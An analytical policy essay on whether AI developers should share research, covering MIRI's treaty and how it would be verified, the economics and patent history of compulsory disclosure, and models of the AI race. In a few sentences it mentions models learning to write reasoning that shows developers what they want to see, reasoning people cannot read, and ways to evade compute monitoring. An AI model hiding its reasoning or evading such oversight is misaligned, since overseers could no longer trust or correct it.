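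Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 all six agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities in their models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and newly discovered abilities that could cause serious harm. This sharing probably needs no law, because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's, so every member gains from an early warning. But the agreement doesn't cover training methods, and all six members are American. The exchanges are also confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the members hold back.

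In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more but made more mistakes. No American law required the companies to publish these results, which were awkward for both.

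The two companies used models that were already on sale, though, and neither saw how the other had trained them. Their trust was also limited. A few weeks before publication, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to its models, saying OpenAI's staff had broken terms that forbid customers to use the service to build a competing product. The cooperation continued only because Anthropic chose to keep access open for safety testing.

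The most recent case began on 30 November 2026, when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily manipulate it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

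No treaty organisation would have obtained those figures in four days. A competitor can learn from them roughly how far Anthropic has got, but not how it got there, so the company lost little by publishing them. But if Kaplan is right that developers could manipulate the measure, somebody would have to check the figures before any limit depended on them, and voluntary publication doesn't give anyone the right to do that.

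In all these cases, sharing the information either helped the companies or did them little harm, and none of them handed over a training recipe. Voluntary exchange therefore seems good enough for urgent warnings among companies that want to cooperate, but poor for information that would take away a company's advantage or show that it had been reckless. Companies can also stop sharing whenever they like, as the drop in participation in the Foundation Model Transparency Index showed.

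*AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks* (Swartz, 2026) reports that Altman and Amodei told the Council that voluntary measures were insufficient. VandeHei and Allen quote Amodei's view that only a legal mandate can ensure "universal compliance". Sacks would reply that large companies have their own reasons to want such a law. They may, but that doesn't explain how a voluntary system would deal with a developer that refused to join.

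### MIRI's ban on dangerous research

MIRI would object to sharing even if every company and government could be trusted with a secret. Scher and colleagues think nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, so an American one would be as dangerous as a Chinese one. Their draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

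The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is below the frontier of early 2025, since Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

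These limits on chips would soon become ineffective if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year. Sixteen H100s running at half their rated speed would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After four more years of progress at that rate, the same chips could train an equally able model in under three weeks. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to keep the limits effective.

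Their draft restricts research only if it would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its abilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the computing power needed
- methods of spreading training across many sites, if they would allow superintelligence to be developed outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the computing limits
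- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Another version, *Article VIII*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is much broader. It covers any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that raises their abilities or makes AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use, so a company that found a cheaper way to run an existing chatbot would be doing restricted research. It also restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, the approach behind today's models.

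MIRI's plan includes compulsory disclosure across borders. An international office, the Research Controls division, would sort restricted research into two classes, controlled and prohibited. Scientists could continue controlled research under their government's supervision, but their laboratories would have to let the division review it. Nobody could do prohibited research, and member states could not fund, teach, publish or otherwise support it. Reports of accidental prohibited discoveries would also go to the division.

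### How inspectors would check a research ban

Developing a new idea doesn't require a building that satellites could photograph, so inspectors would mostly have to monitor people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only a few hundred are critical to frontier development. They reached the rough total by counting the 2,708 contributors named in six companies' technical papers, then raising that number to allow for companies that publish no such list.

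American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects or now worked on related ones. A researcher's own government could sit in on the interview. The officials would also track where these people worked, and both countries would station auditors in organisations such as former AI companies. *Article IX*, from the book's website, would also have researchers' whereabouts monitored.

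Permitted training runs would provide another check. Developers could use only approved methods for runs between the two limits, so an unfamiliar technique in one of them would suggest forbidden research. Whistleblowers could get asylum, and companies could not enforce confidentiality agreements against them. Scher and colleagues also want financial incentives, and cite a programme set up in 1994 that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

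This surveillance might work against a large programme, which would need many well-known researchers and a lot of chips. But Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers could explore a different approach to AI without anyone noticing. The surveillance would also seriously burden researchers who had done nothing wrong, and the book's version would increase that burden by restricting more subjects. The draft also requires the treaty's council to reach consensus before a surprise inspection. The United States and China would be the council's first members, so either could block a surprise inspection of itself.

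### Which safety work would continue

The treaty would permit and encourage AI research for specific purposes, such as diagnosing disease, discovering drugs or modelling the climate. Researchers could also test existing models for danger or study how they work internally, because the treaty restricts these activities only if they lead to more capable systems or cheaper training. The organisation running the treaty would lead research into better ways of monitoring chips.

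However, Article VIII contains no general exemption for safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as safety work but also made OpenAI's models much more useful, so the Research Controls division would have had good grounds to restrict it. The division could class such work as controlled and let it continue, but its officials would have to judge in advance whether a safety technique would also make models more powerful.

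Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the treaty's restrictions only after alignment researchers have built a years-long record of solving the problems they study. But Scher and colleagues also expect far harder problems to appear only in more advanced systems, which the treaty would prevent anyone from building. Success with today's models might therefore be weak evidence that going further is safe. The suggested conditions also include a globally monitored development project, which could perhaps advance in small steps. That would help, but it would mean accepting some of the risk the ban is meant to avoid.

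### Where the opponents of sharing disagree

The US government and MIRI would both oppose a rule that made OpenAI give its training methods to a Chinese company. The government wants American companies to keep using and improving those methods, while MIRI wants work on better ones to stop everywhere. The AI Futures Project would make companies publish nearly everything, though it agrees with MIRI about much of the danger. Two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, gave feedback on MIRI's paper.

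| Question | US government | MIRI | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should companies develop more powerful methods? | Yes | No, until superintelligence can be made safe | Yes, but slowly, and not methods that governments agree to ban |
| May a company publish a new training method? | If it chooses | Not if the method is prohibited | It must, with few exceptions |
| Who sees research that stays secret? | The company, and its own government where the law requires | International officials, for controlled research | Official monitors see some of it, but no human sees the weights |
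| Who sets the limits? | Each country | A council led by the United States and China, with a technical body | Each country, within an agreement between the United States and China |

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up the American lead. For the government, that makes it worse than many sharing plans, which would at least let American companies continue. In MIRI's view, national secrecy affects only which country reaches the disaster first. An argument for keeping a particular method secret therefore doesn't settle whether anyone should be looking for the next one.

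### What supporters of sharing reply

Supporters of sharing answer that secrecy makes regulators depend on the companies they regulate for both information and the expertise to judge it. Constantin reports that Sacks questioned the independence of METR, the evaluator that now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Yet Sacks opposes an approval system, which would give the government its own inspectors. If METR is not independent enough, officials have more need to see the evidence themselves.

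The US government could solve this problem for itself by requiring disclosure at home and keeping the results secret. That would protect its lead, and it is probably the national-control camp's best answer. But it would leave every other government dependent on the US government as well as on the companies. Kratsios tells those governments to write their own laws, which is hard to do well for systems they can't examine.

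Foreign regulators may not need training recipes to oversee AI developers. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said at the General Assembly that countries leading in AI must share information about emerging safety risks, according to Xinhua. Incident reports and independent test results would provide much of that information with little loss to the American lead. A foreign regulator would need to see the training methods mainly to judge how a company trains its models or to predict what those models will be able to do next.

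The argument about dependence applies to MIRI's plan in a different way. Companies would hold fewer secrets under a ban, but the Research Controls division would have to recognise dangerous methods that nobody was allowed to study openly. It would need advice from former frontier researchers, whose knowledge would slowly go out of date. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether the division had banned too much, or whether powerful members were using the ban to keep a useful technology from poorer countries. Under total research transparency, anyone could examine the work and challenge the decision.

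MIRI's best answer is that banning a harmless method is easier to correct than publishing a dangerous one. The division can lift a mistaken ban later, and the world has lost some time, but if a company publishes a method that makes superintelligence easy to build, nobody can withdraw it. This argument is persuasive for a discovery that would otherwise remain unknown. It is less so for one that several groups are about to make anyway, because secrecy would then provide only a short delay, and outside experts would lose that time to prepare.

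## Whether developers would still invest and what they would hide

The US government wants American companies to keep improving their methods, and most plans for sharing assume that someone will keep paying for the research. A company pays for research only if it expects to keep enough of the gain. Economists call the ability to keep the gain appropriability. A developer that finds a better way to train models can keep the gain by hiding the method, using it before anyone else can, or owning something that rivals need to use it. A duty to publish removes the secrecy and shortens the head start.

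The return on research depends on how long a developer's lead lasts, as a hypothetical example shows. A developer can spend $600 million on a new training method that will earn it an extra $200 million for each month in which no rival has the method. If rivals need six months to develop it independently, the developer earns $1.2 billion, for a profit of $600 million. If it has to publish the method and rivals catch up in a month, it earns $200 million and loses $400 million overall. It needs a three-month lead to break even.

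Research also often fails. If this method had only an even chance of working, a six-month lead would be worth $600 million on average, which just covers the cost. Developers need a longer lead to justify funding a project that is less likely to succeed, so a duty to publish would probably end the riskiest projects first.

Secrecy also wastes money. If five companies each spend $600 million looking for the same method, the industry spends $3 billion to find it. If they had to publish, one company could do the work for all five, but each would prefer to wait for another to do it. They could split the $600 million and pay $120 million each, but none would gain a lead over the others, so the method would have to be worth $120 million to a company whose competitors also use it.

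### What developers would keep after publishing

It often would be worth that much, because a rival that has read a training recipe still needs chips to run it. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on building AI in 2025, according to *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, which forecast $650 billion for 2026. By October, the four companies planned to spend as much as $740 billion in 2026, according to figures reported by Fortune. Most of that money buys data centres and equipment, which developers keep even if they publish their research.

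Suppose the new method also lets the developer serve more customers with the chips it already owns, and that this is worth $500 million even if every rival uses the method too. The project is then worth funding with a lead of only one month.

| Lead over rivals | Income from the lead | Result after the $600 million cost | Result with the extra $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $200 million | Loss of $400 million | Gain of $100 million |
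| 3 months | $600 million | Break even | Gain of $500 million |
| 6 months | $1.2 billion | Gain of $600 million | Gain of $1.1 billion |

Developers would also keep their customers, at least for a while, since a business that has built its software around one company's models can't switch quickly. They would keep much of their training data, which would stay private even if all research were shared. And they would keep their staff, though perhaps at lower salaries. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years. A company paying that much is partly buying knowledge of its competitors' unpublished methods, which it could get for free if they were published.

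Some of the spending on chips would still be at risk. If shared methods let ten companies offer equally good models, prices would fall and every data centre would earn less. Amazon, Microsoft and Google might gain customers, because they rent computing power to other businesses, including those that would train models with the published methods. A developer that rents its chips and depends on one family of models for its income would have much more to lose.

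### Whether weaker incentives are a cost or the purpose

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, accused *AI 2040* of proposing "expropriations and forced IP diffusion" while assuming that these would hardly affect profits. In *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project denied assuming this and said it expects its policies to cut AI companies' profits dramatically in the short run, compared with an unrestrained race. It also accepted that publication would remove much of the commercial reason to develop new algorithms, and called this "a feature, not a bug".

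The plan is already meant to steer companies away from new algorithms and towards larger training runs, so if publication moved money out of research and into chips, that would be an intended effect.

Whether this is a loss depends on what the abandoned research would have produced. The authors think AI as capable as the best human expert in every field would spread through the economy quickly enough without further haste. Krier doesn't expect anything like the 50% annual growth in their scenario for 2032. Someone who sees AI as an ordinary, very useful technology will think each abandoned method delays cheaper services or better medicines. Someone who expects superintelligence may think the delay is well worth the economic loss. Their disagreement is really about how dangerous the next methods are, which economics can't settle.

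A more awkward problem for the proposal is that publication weakens the reward for every new method, including desirable ones. The proposal's own example favours publication. Developers have a reason to work on models that reason in a form people can't read, because whoever succeeded might get an advantage, even though many researchers would be sorry to lose readable reasoning. If competitors could see the result at once, nobody would gain much by going first. Under confidential inspection, the advantage would survive, and the company would also have a reason to persuade the inspectors that its method was harmless. But publication would also end commercial funding for a cheaper way to keep a model's reasoning readable. Governments would have to pay for such work or let companies earn something from it.

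Publication might also weaken the incentive less than either side supposes, because the first company to use a method still gets a short head start and some progress is hard to copy even after publication. That would ease Krier's concern that companies will invent less, but it would also make it less likely that they lose interest in being first, as the AI Futures Project hopes. A supporter of sharing can't promise both that loss of interest and as much invention as before.

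### What happened when governments opened up patents

The closest historical evidence comes from patents, which protect inventions differently from trade secrets. An inventor who takes out a patent publishes the invention and in return can stop others from using it, even if they discover it independently. This right now usually lasts for 20 years from filing. A trade secret can last forever, but it gives no protection against a rival that makes the same discovery or learns the secret lawfully. A company that has to publish a trade secret can therefore no longer charge for it, while a company that has to license a patent may still collect a fee.

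In 1956 the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all its existing patents free of charge. It had previously asked for 1 to 6% of the sales price. The settlement covered 7,820 patents, 1.3% of all those in force in the United States. Most came from Bell Labs, whose researchers had invented the transistor. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) compared 4,533 of these patents with about 70,000 others from the same years and technical classes that inventors had cited equally often before the case. A new patent has to cite the earlier ones it builds on, so citations give a rough count of follow-on inventions.

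From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited Bell's patents 17% more than expected from the comparison group. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors but about 6% among large, established companies. General Electric and three other companies that already had access to Bell's patents didn't cite them any more than before, which makes it more likely that the settlement caused the increase.

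In telecommunications, however, Watzinger and colleagues found no increase. Bell's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Bell's own factories and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a rival with free use of the patents had nobody to sell to. This is encouraging for a frontier developer that worries about losing its market, but it also suggests that publishing methods may not be enough to create new competitors.

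Bell built on its own inventions less than before. For every 100 of its patents, other companies' citations rose by about two a year, while Bell's own citations of them fell by 0.6, to roughly a third below the level expected from the comparison. But Bell Labs kept growing, from 6,000 staff in 1950 to 10,000 in 1955 and 12,000 in 1960.

That growth offers AI developers little reassurance. Regulators allowed Bell a set rate of return, so it could recover the cost of research from its telephone customers. The free licences applied only to old patents, and Bell could still charge reasonable royalties on new ones. Bell also did no business in the industries where the new inventions appeared. Watzinger and colleagues point out that the case therefore probably shows the benefit of wider access without the disincentive a company would face if its competitors got the licences.

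American policy after the First World War came closer to an international transfer. According to the Cato Institute's *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, the government confiscated 4,706 German-owned patents and licensed 1,246 of them to American companies for a royalty. In *Compulsory Licensing*, Moser and Voena (2012) studied 727 of the licensed patents, all in chemistry. They compared 336 narrow technical fields in which American companies had received licences with about 6,900 in which they had not. American inventors later patented about 20% more in the licensed fields. Companies chose what to license, so the licensed fields were not random, but several checks suggested that this made the estimate too low.

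The full effect took eight or nine years to appear, partly because the patents left out so much. The German company BASF had withheld essential details of the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser and explosives, and American companies needed almost a decade to reproduce it. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia failed to make a gout drug from the confiscated patent. Moser and Voena also found that Du Pont gained about four times as much from the patents it licensed itself as from those that other companies licensed, so companies seem to have learned more from using the patented inventions than from reading the patents.

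A frontier developer's code and training logs would reveal far more than BASF's patent did. Competitors with enough chips could probably use them within weeks or months, so others would benefit and the developer would lose out much sooner.

German companies apparently kept inventing despite compulsory licensing. Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that licensing was associated with a 28% increase in invention in Germany in the affected fields. This is the most direct evidence about companies whose patents were licensed, and it counts against the simple claim that compulsory licensing kills research. But the confiscation followed a world war, so German companies could treat it as a one-time event. They soon returned to the American market and took out new patents there. A developer with a standing duty to publish every future method would have no similar chance to protect new work.

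A change in American patent law tested the effect of earlier disclosure alone. The patent office began publishing most applications filed from late November 2000 after 18 months instead of when it granted the patent, which brought publication forward by about two years. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) compared American patents with unaffected European patents on the same inventions. After the change, other inventors cited the American patents sooner and more often, and there were signs that companies duplicated less of each other's work. Listed companies in fields where patents took longest to be granted increased their research spending. However, they still expected exclusive rights once their patents were granted, and applicants who did not want foreign patents could opt out of early publication.

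The US government did the reverse of mandatory sharing during the Second World War, when it issued secrecy orders on about 11,000 patent applications, mostly in fields such as radar and electronics. It lifted nearly all of them when the war ended. Daniel Gross found in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019) that later inventors built less on the affected work and that companies moved their patenting into other fields, an effect that lasted until at least 1960. The orders also seem to have kept the technology out of public view, as someone trying to suppress dangerous AI methods would want.

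Together, these studies are fairly good evidence that other people invent more when they can see and use a leading company's work, but much weaker evidence that the company would pay to develop its next method if it had to give that one away too.

### Developers that publish and still spend

Some AI companies publish a great deal by choice. *Publish or profit* (Hemmadi, 2024) describes how the Canadian company Cohere released Aya, a model that works in 101 languages, with its training data. Thousands of outside researchers helped build Aya, and Cohere used what it learned to improve a product it sells. Cohere still held back other data and some performance improvements. Richard Socher, the head of the AI company You.com, told Hemmadi that publishing makes sense for a start-up only once it earns a profit.

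The same mixture was visible in 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and let anyone download the weights 12 days later. By early December it led the open-weight models on one independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Alibaba, which also has many downloadable models, launched its new flagship Qwen4-Max in November but did not release the weights, according to Bloomberg. Moonshot's release shows that a company can fund a very expensive model and still give it away, but Alibaba's decision suggests that a company willing to share other models may withhold its best one.

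Meta has invested heavily both when it was fairly open and since it became more secretive. Its transparency score fell by almost half in 2025, and it planned to spend up to $145 billion in 2026. Advertising pays for most of this spending, so Meta's investment may depend less on secret methods than a pure AI company's would.

All of these companies chose what to release and when. A company that is behind has good reasons to publish, because free models attract users and outside researchers may improve them, but the leader has fewer reasons. Moonshot's behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI or Anthropic would do under a law that made them publish first.

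### Paying companies for what they lose

Governments could try to protect investment by paying for the research they make companies share. Apart from any legal claim to compensation, the right amount depends on the government's aim. In the invented example, cutting the developer's lead from six months to one reduces its income by $1 billion. The government would have to pay all of that to leave the company no worse off, but if it only wanted the research to happen, it could pay a little over $400 million, enough to turn the loss into a small gain.

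Paying companies for secrets they have already discovered isn't needed to encourage that research. But if a government took ten years of research without paying for it and promised never to do so again, few investors would fund the eleventh year without allowing for the chance that it would break its promise.

Setting a price is harder still. In 1839 the French government bought the daguerreotype, an early form of photography, in exchange for lifetime pensions for Louis Daguerre and his late partner's son, and then published the process for everyone to use. In 1998 the economist Michael Kremer proposed that governments auction patents to find their value. The government would usually pay the inventor a price based on the bids and make the patent free to use, but would occasionally sell it to the highest bidder so that bidders had to be serious. This works because anyone can read a patent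 before bidding, but a rival can't tell what a secret training recipe is worth without seeing it, and after seeing it no longer needs to buy it.

A royalty would avoid the need to guess a method's value in advance. Developers would publish a method immediately and collect a fee from each company that used it. An owner would normally struggle to find out whether a competitor was using its method inside a data centre, but under total research transparency the competitor's training logs would be public. The fee would restore the incentive to invest in research, which the AI Futures Project wants to weaken, so a royalty suits people who want sharing for oversight better than those who want sharing to slow progress.

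Delaying publication would cost governments nothing. If inspectors saw a method at once and the public saw it three months later, rivals that needed another month to copy it would be four months behind. The developer in the example would gain $200 million. During those three months, however, only the inspectors could catch a dangerous mistake.

An agreement would also have to settle who pays to compensate developers. If the US Treasury compensated an American developer for a method that Chinese companies then used, American taxpayers would be financing foreign competitors. Members could instead pay into a common fund according to how much AI computing power they have, so that at least the countries best able to use the research would pay the most.

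*Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* suggests another reason for investors to accept a loss, which is that profits will fall to zero if the race continues and ends in human extinction. This is true, but it persuades only people who think extinction is likely. On financial grounds alone, an investor who put the chance of extinction at 10% would accept a plan that removed the danger only if it cost less than a tenth of expected profits, and the response predicts a dramatic cut.

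In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes an approach that would instead make investors feel safer. Private companies with shareholders from many countries would develop AGI, and governments would be less likely to seize their property. Foreign shareholders would get a share of the profits, which answers part of the complaint about unequal benefits. But shareholders don't normally see training recipes, so a foreign regulator would need a separate right to see them.

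### How companies might avoid disclosure

A company that has to disclose a valuable method without full compensation will look for ways to disclose less. One reader of the AI Futures Project's reply predicted that AI companies would use their influence over governments to "obstruct, dodge, cheat". Frontier developers have no duty to publish their research, so nobody has seen how they would respond to one, but companies have responded to weaker duties in most of the ways critics expect.

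Delay is the best-documented way of avoiding a sharing requirement. The Bell settlement made patents royalty-free only if the patent office had published them before a date in January 1956, so each patent that missed the date could still earn royalties. Bell could foresee these terms by early 1955, and Watzinger and colleagues found that its pending applications then began to be published more slowly than comparable ones. An AI rule with a fixed starting date, or one that applied only above a certain size of training run, would encourage the same behaviour.

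BASF's ammonia patent shows that a company can also publish a document and leave out the part that matters. A milder version of this already happens when companies publish AI research voluntarily. Hemmadi reports that the software company ServiceNow replaces its own datasets with public ones before it publishes, and sometimes applies for legal protection of its ideas first. A law that required the full code would leave less room for this. But total research transparency would keep some data sealed, and a company might try to redesign its best methods so that the valuable part counted as data, though this is only a prediction.

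In the American antitrust case over Google's search engine, Judge Amit Mehta criticised the company, which is the parent of a frontier AI developer, in 2024 for the lengths to which it went to avoid creating a paper trail. Google had let employees' chat messages disappear after a day, and staff had copied lawyers into ordinary emails so that the company could claim the emails were confidential legal advice. AI researchers would find it harder to hide an experiment, because the computers running it keep logs. They could more easily stop recording why they tried it or what they planned to do next, but this would cause confusion in a large team.

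Relabelling would be easiest under a vague rule. Planned Obsolescence notes that many AI companies say they intend not to put "too much training pressure" on their models' written reasoning, since a model might learn to write what its developer wants to see. Several have reported training on that reasoning by accident. If a law used the same words, each company would decide how much was too much. Inspectors working in confidence would have to notice any abuse without help from competitors.

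Companies may also comply fully but change what they work on. After 1956 Bell moved its research towards telephones, the only business the settlement let it stay in. The wartime secrecy orders led companies to invent in other fields. AI developers would probably put more money into whatever they didn't have to share, such as private data or software that runs well only on their own hardware.

The claim that developers would move research abroad is still a prediction. It would be a danger if one country acted alone, but an agreement that included both the United States and China would leave few places with enough chips for frontier work. It is easier for a company to keep a product out of a market than to move its research. In 2024, Meta withheld from the European Union a model that could interpret images, and blamed unpredictable regulation.

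The AI Futures Project's worry that companies would skip embarrassing safety tests is also a prediction, but something similar happened in American hospitals. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates for heart bypass surgery. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues found in *Is More Information Better?* (2003) that surgeons then operated on healthier patients, and that outcomes for sicker patients got worse. A developer could improve its safety record by not testing whether its model lies, much as a surgeon could improve the published figure by refusing a difficult case. A law could reduce this danger by requiring every developer to run some specified tests and letting outsiders choose others.

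## Whether sharing slows the race or helps rivals catch up

A duty to share research would shorten a developer's lead and reduce what it gains by staying ahead, which would affect both how much it invests and how carefully it works. Supporters of sharing expect less racing, because a company has little reason to rush towards a discovery it can't keep. Opponents think a company with a rival close behind would race harder and might skip safety work to stay in front. Both effects are plausible, and a simple mathematical model shows how they combine.

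### A race in which precautions cost time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number for how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winning team's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

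A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", a number from 0 to 1. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity is therefore also the size of the prize, or how much more a team values its own success than a rival's.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.2 ahead, and both have an enmity of 0.8, meaning each values its own success at 1 and the other's at 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, it would have a 50% chance of success, so staying behind would be worth 0.1 to the other team. That team could instead win by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.3, which would give it a nearly 30% chance of success. It would overtake, so the leader has to lower its safety level. If the leader chooses 0.25, the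 other team would have to drop to just under 0.05 to win, and staying behind is also worth 0.05. The other team no longer gains by overtaking, so the leader can stop there, with a 75% chance of disaster.

In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster.

| Lead | Enmity 0.8 | Enmity 0.4 | Enmity 0.2 |
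|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 87.5% | 75% | 50% |

Compulsory sharing would raise the risk of disaster by shortening the leader's lead, but lower it by shrinking the prize and so reducing the enmity between rivals. The net effect depends on whether the lead or the enmity falls by the larger proportion. If sharing halves both, the risk stays the same. If it halves the lead from 0.4 to 0.2 but cuts enmity by only a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.6, the leader becomes less careful and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

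This suggests that what developers share matters more than how much they share. Giving rivals part of the profits, or cheap use of the finished model, makes winning the race less valuable without shortening the lead. Publishing training recipes makes winning less valuable and also shortens the lead, by an amount that depends on the leader's other advantages. Two American companies with similar numbers of chips might end up almost level, while the United States would keep much of its lead over China because it has far more computing power.

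Sharing research does less to lower the stakes of a race between governments than of one between companies. A company that loses the race mostly loses customers, and access to the winner's methods would help it win some of them back. A government may be more afraid of what a rival's armed forces would do with the AI, and that fear could remain even if both countries knew how to build it. Armstrong and colleagues still list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity, along with building trust, merging into joint projects and agreeing on common aims.

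### When knowing a rival's position adds to the danger

Developers could also disclose how capable their models are without disclosing how they built them. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, this can make a disaster more likely, even though it looks like a safer form of sharing. They compare teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's.

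Their formulas give the following results for two teams. In the first row, enmity is 1, its maximum, and capabilities vary by twice the most a team could gain from dropping every precaution. In the second row, enmity is 0.5 and capabilities vary only by that maximum gain, so cutting corners is a better substitute for skill.

| Situation | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
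|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity, skill matters more | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity, skill matters less | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, has little reason to take risks, because it may already be ahead. Knowing that it is weak gives a team more reason to take them, but it will win only if its rivals are weak too. When every team knows every capability, even a very strong leader takes fewer precautions if a rival is close behind. Publishing capability measurements would therefore raise the danger in the first row from 33% to 42%. It would lower the danger in the second row, because a leader needs only a modest lead to be careful when the teams are less hostile.

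The column for complete ignorance is of little practical use now. Armstrong and colleagues thought it described AI research in 2013, when nobody knew how hard the problem was. Today developers can test each other's products on the day of release, so they already know a good deal about their rivals. They know less about their rivals' unreleased models, so a duty to disclose measurements of those would affect the race most.

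More competitors usually make things worse. With five teams instead of two, the 42% in the first row rises to 67%. Publishing methods worldwide could bring more developers to the frontier, whereas a joint project would reduce their number by merging some of them.

The percentages are illustrations, since nobody can measure enmity or put a developer's capability on this scale. The model also assumes that a given level of safety always slows a team by the same amount. If one company found a way to make its AI safe with less delay and told the others, they could all be more careful without falling behind. The model leaves out this strong argument for sharing safety methods. It also has only one round, so teams can't make a bargain and punish whoever breaks it.

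### A leader that shares to keep its rival out

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, allows such bargains and reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, two states compete over many rounds. In each round a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that hurts both countries. Eventually one discovery will turn out to be "transformative AI", which ends the race, but neither state knows in advance how many discoveries that will take. Until then, each state benefits from its knowledge, especially knowledge its rival lacks.

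The leader offers the laggard a deal. The laggard stops its research, and each time the leader discovers something new, it hands over one older discovery. The gap between them stays the same, and the leader always keeps its newest work, including the breakthrough itself. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing. While the deal holds, the leader is certain to win, and the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without doing research. Fewer accidents happen because only one country is doing research and the laggard receives only what the leader has already tested.

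The size of the gap between the leader and the laggard often decides whether both will agree to a sharing deal. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, each research effort has a 40% chance of producing a discovery, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. The winner gains 1 in every later round and the loser loses 4. If the laggard is one discovery behind, it would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader refuses to share, because it expects to win anyway. Both sides accept the deal only when the gap is two discoveries.

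Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable and the stakes of the final breakthrough are high. If ordinary discoveries are worth very little, a state that is far enough behind gives up the race or accepts a deal, so a wide gap helps. If they are worth too much, both states keep researching no matter how wide the gap is.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a smaller prize always makes the race safer, so it is surprising that a deal in Stafford and Trager's model needs high stakes. When they reduce the loser's cost from 4 to 1, the laggard would accept a deal at any gap, but the leader no longer fears losing enough to offer one. Making winning less important could therefore reduce the pressure to cut corners but also remove the leader's reason to negotiate.

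Paying the laggard to stop often works less well than sharing technology with it. If the leader pays but shares nothing, the gap grows until the laggard can no longer threaten to return to the race, and the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing while it still can, and a leader that expects the laggard to race will stop paying even earlier, so the deal may collapse before it begins. Sharing discoveries preserves the laggard's threat, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. Cash can still work, particularly when discoveries come slowly.

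Stafford and Trager also tested whether the deal needs inspectors. In one version, the leader can't tell whether the laggard is doing secret research. The laggard may still keep the deal, because secret research costs money, might cause an accident that exposes it, and produces discoveries that the laggard can't use widely without giving itself away. Meanwhile, it would get the leader's older discoveries free. Cheating is least attractive when the breakthrough is far off or accidents are likely and harmful.

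In another version, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered. The leader promises to share one discovery at fixed intervals, and the laggard goes back to racing if one doesn't arrive. This can fail through bad luck. A leader that has found nothing new for a long time may run out of discoveries to share, and the laggard can't tell this apart from cheating.

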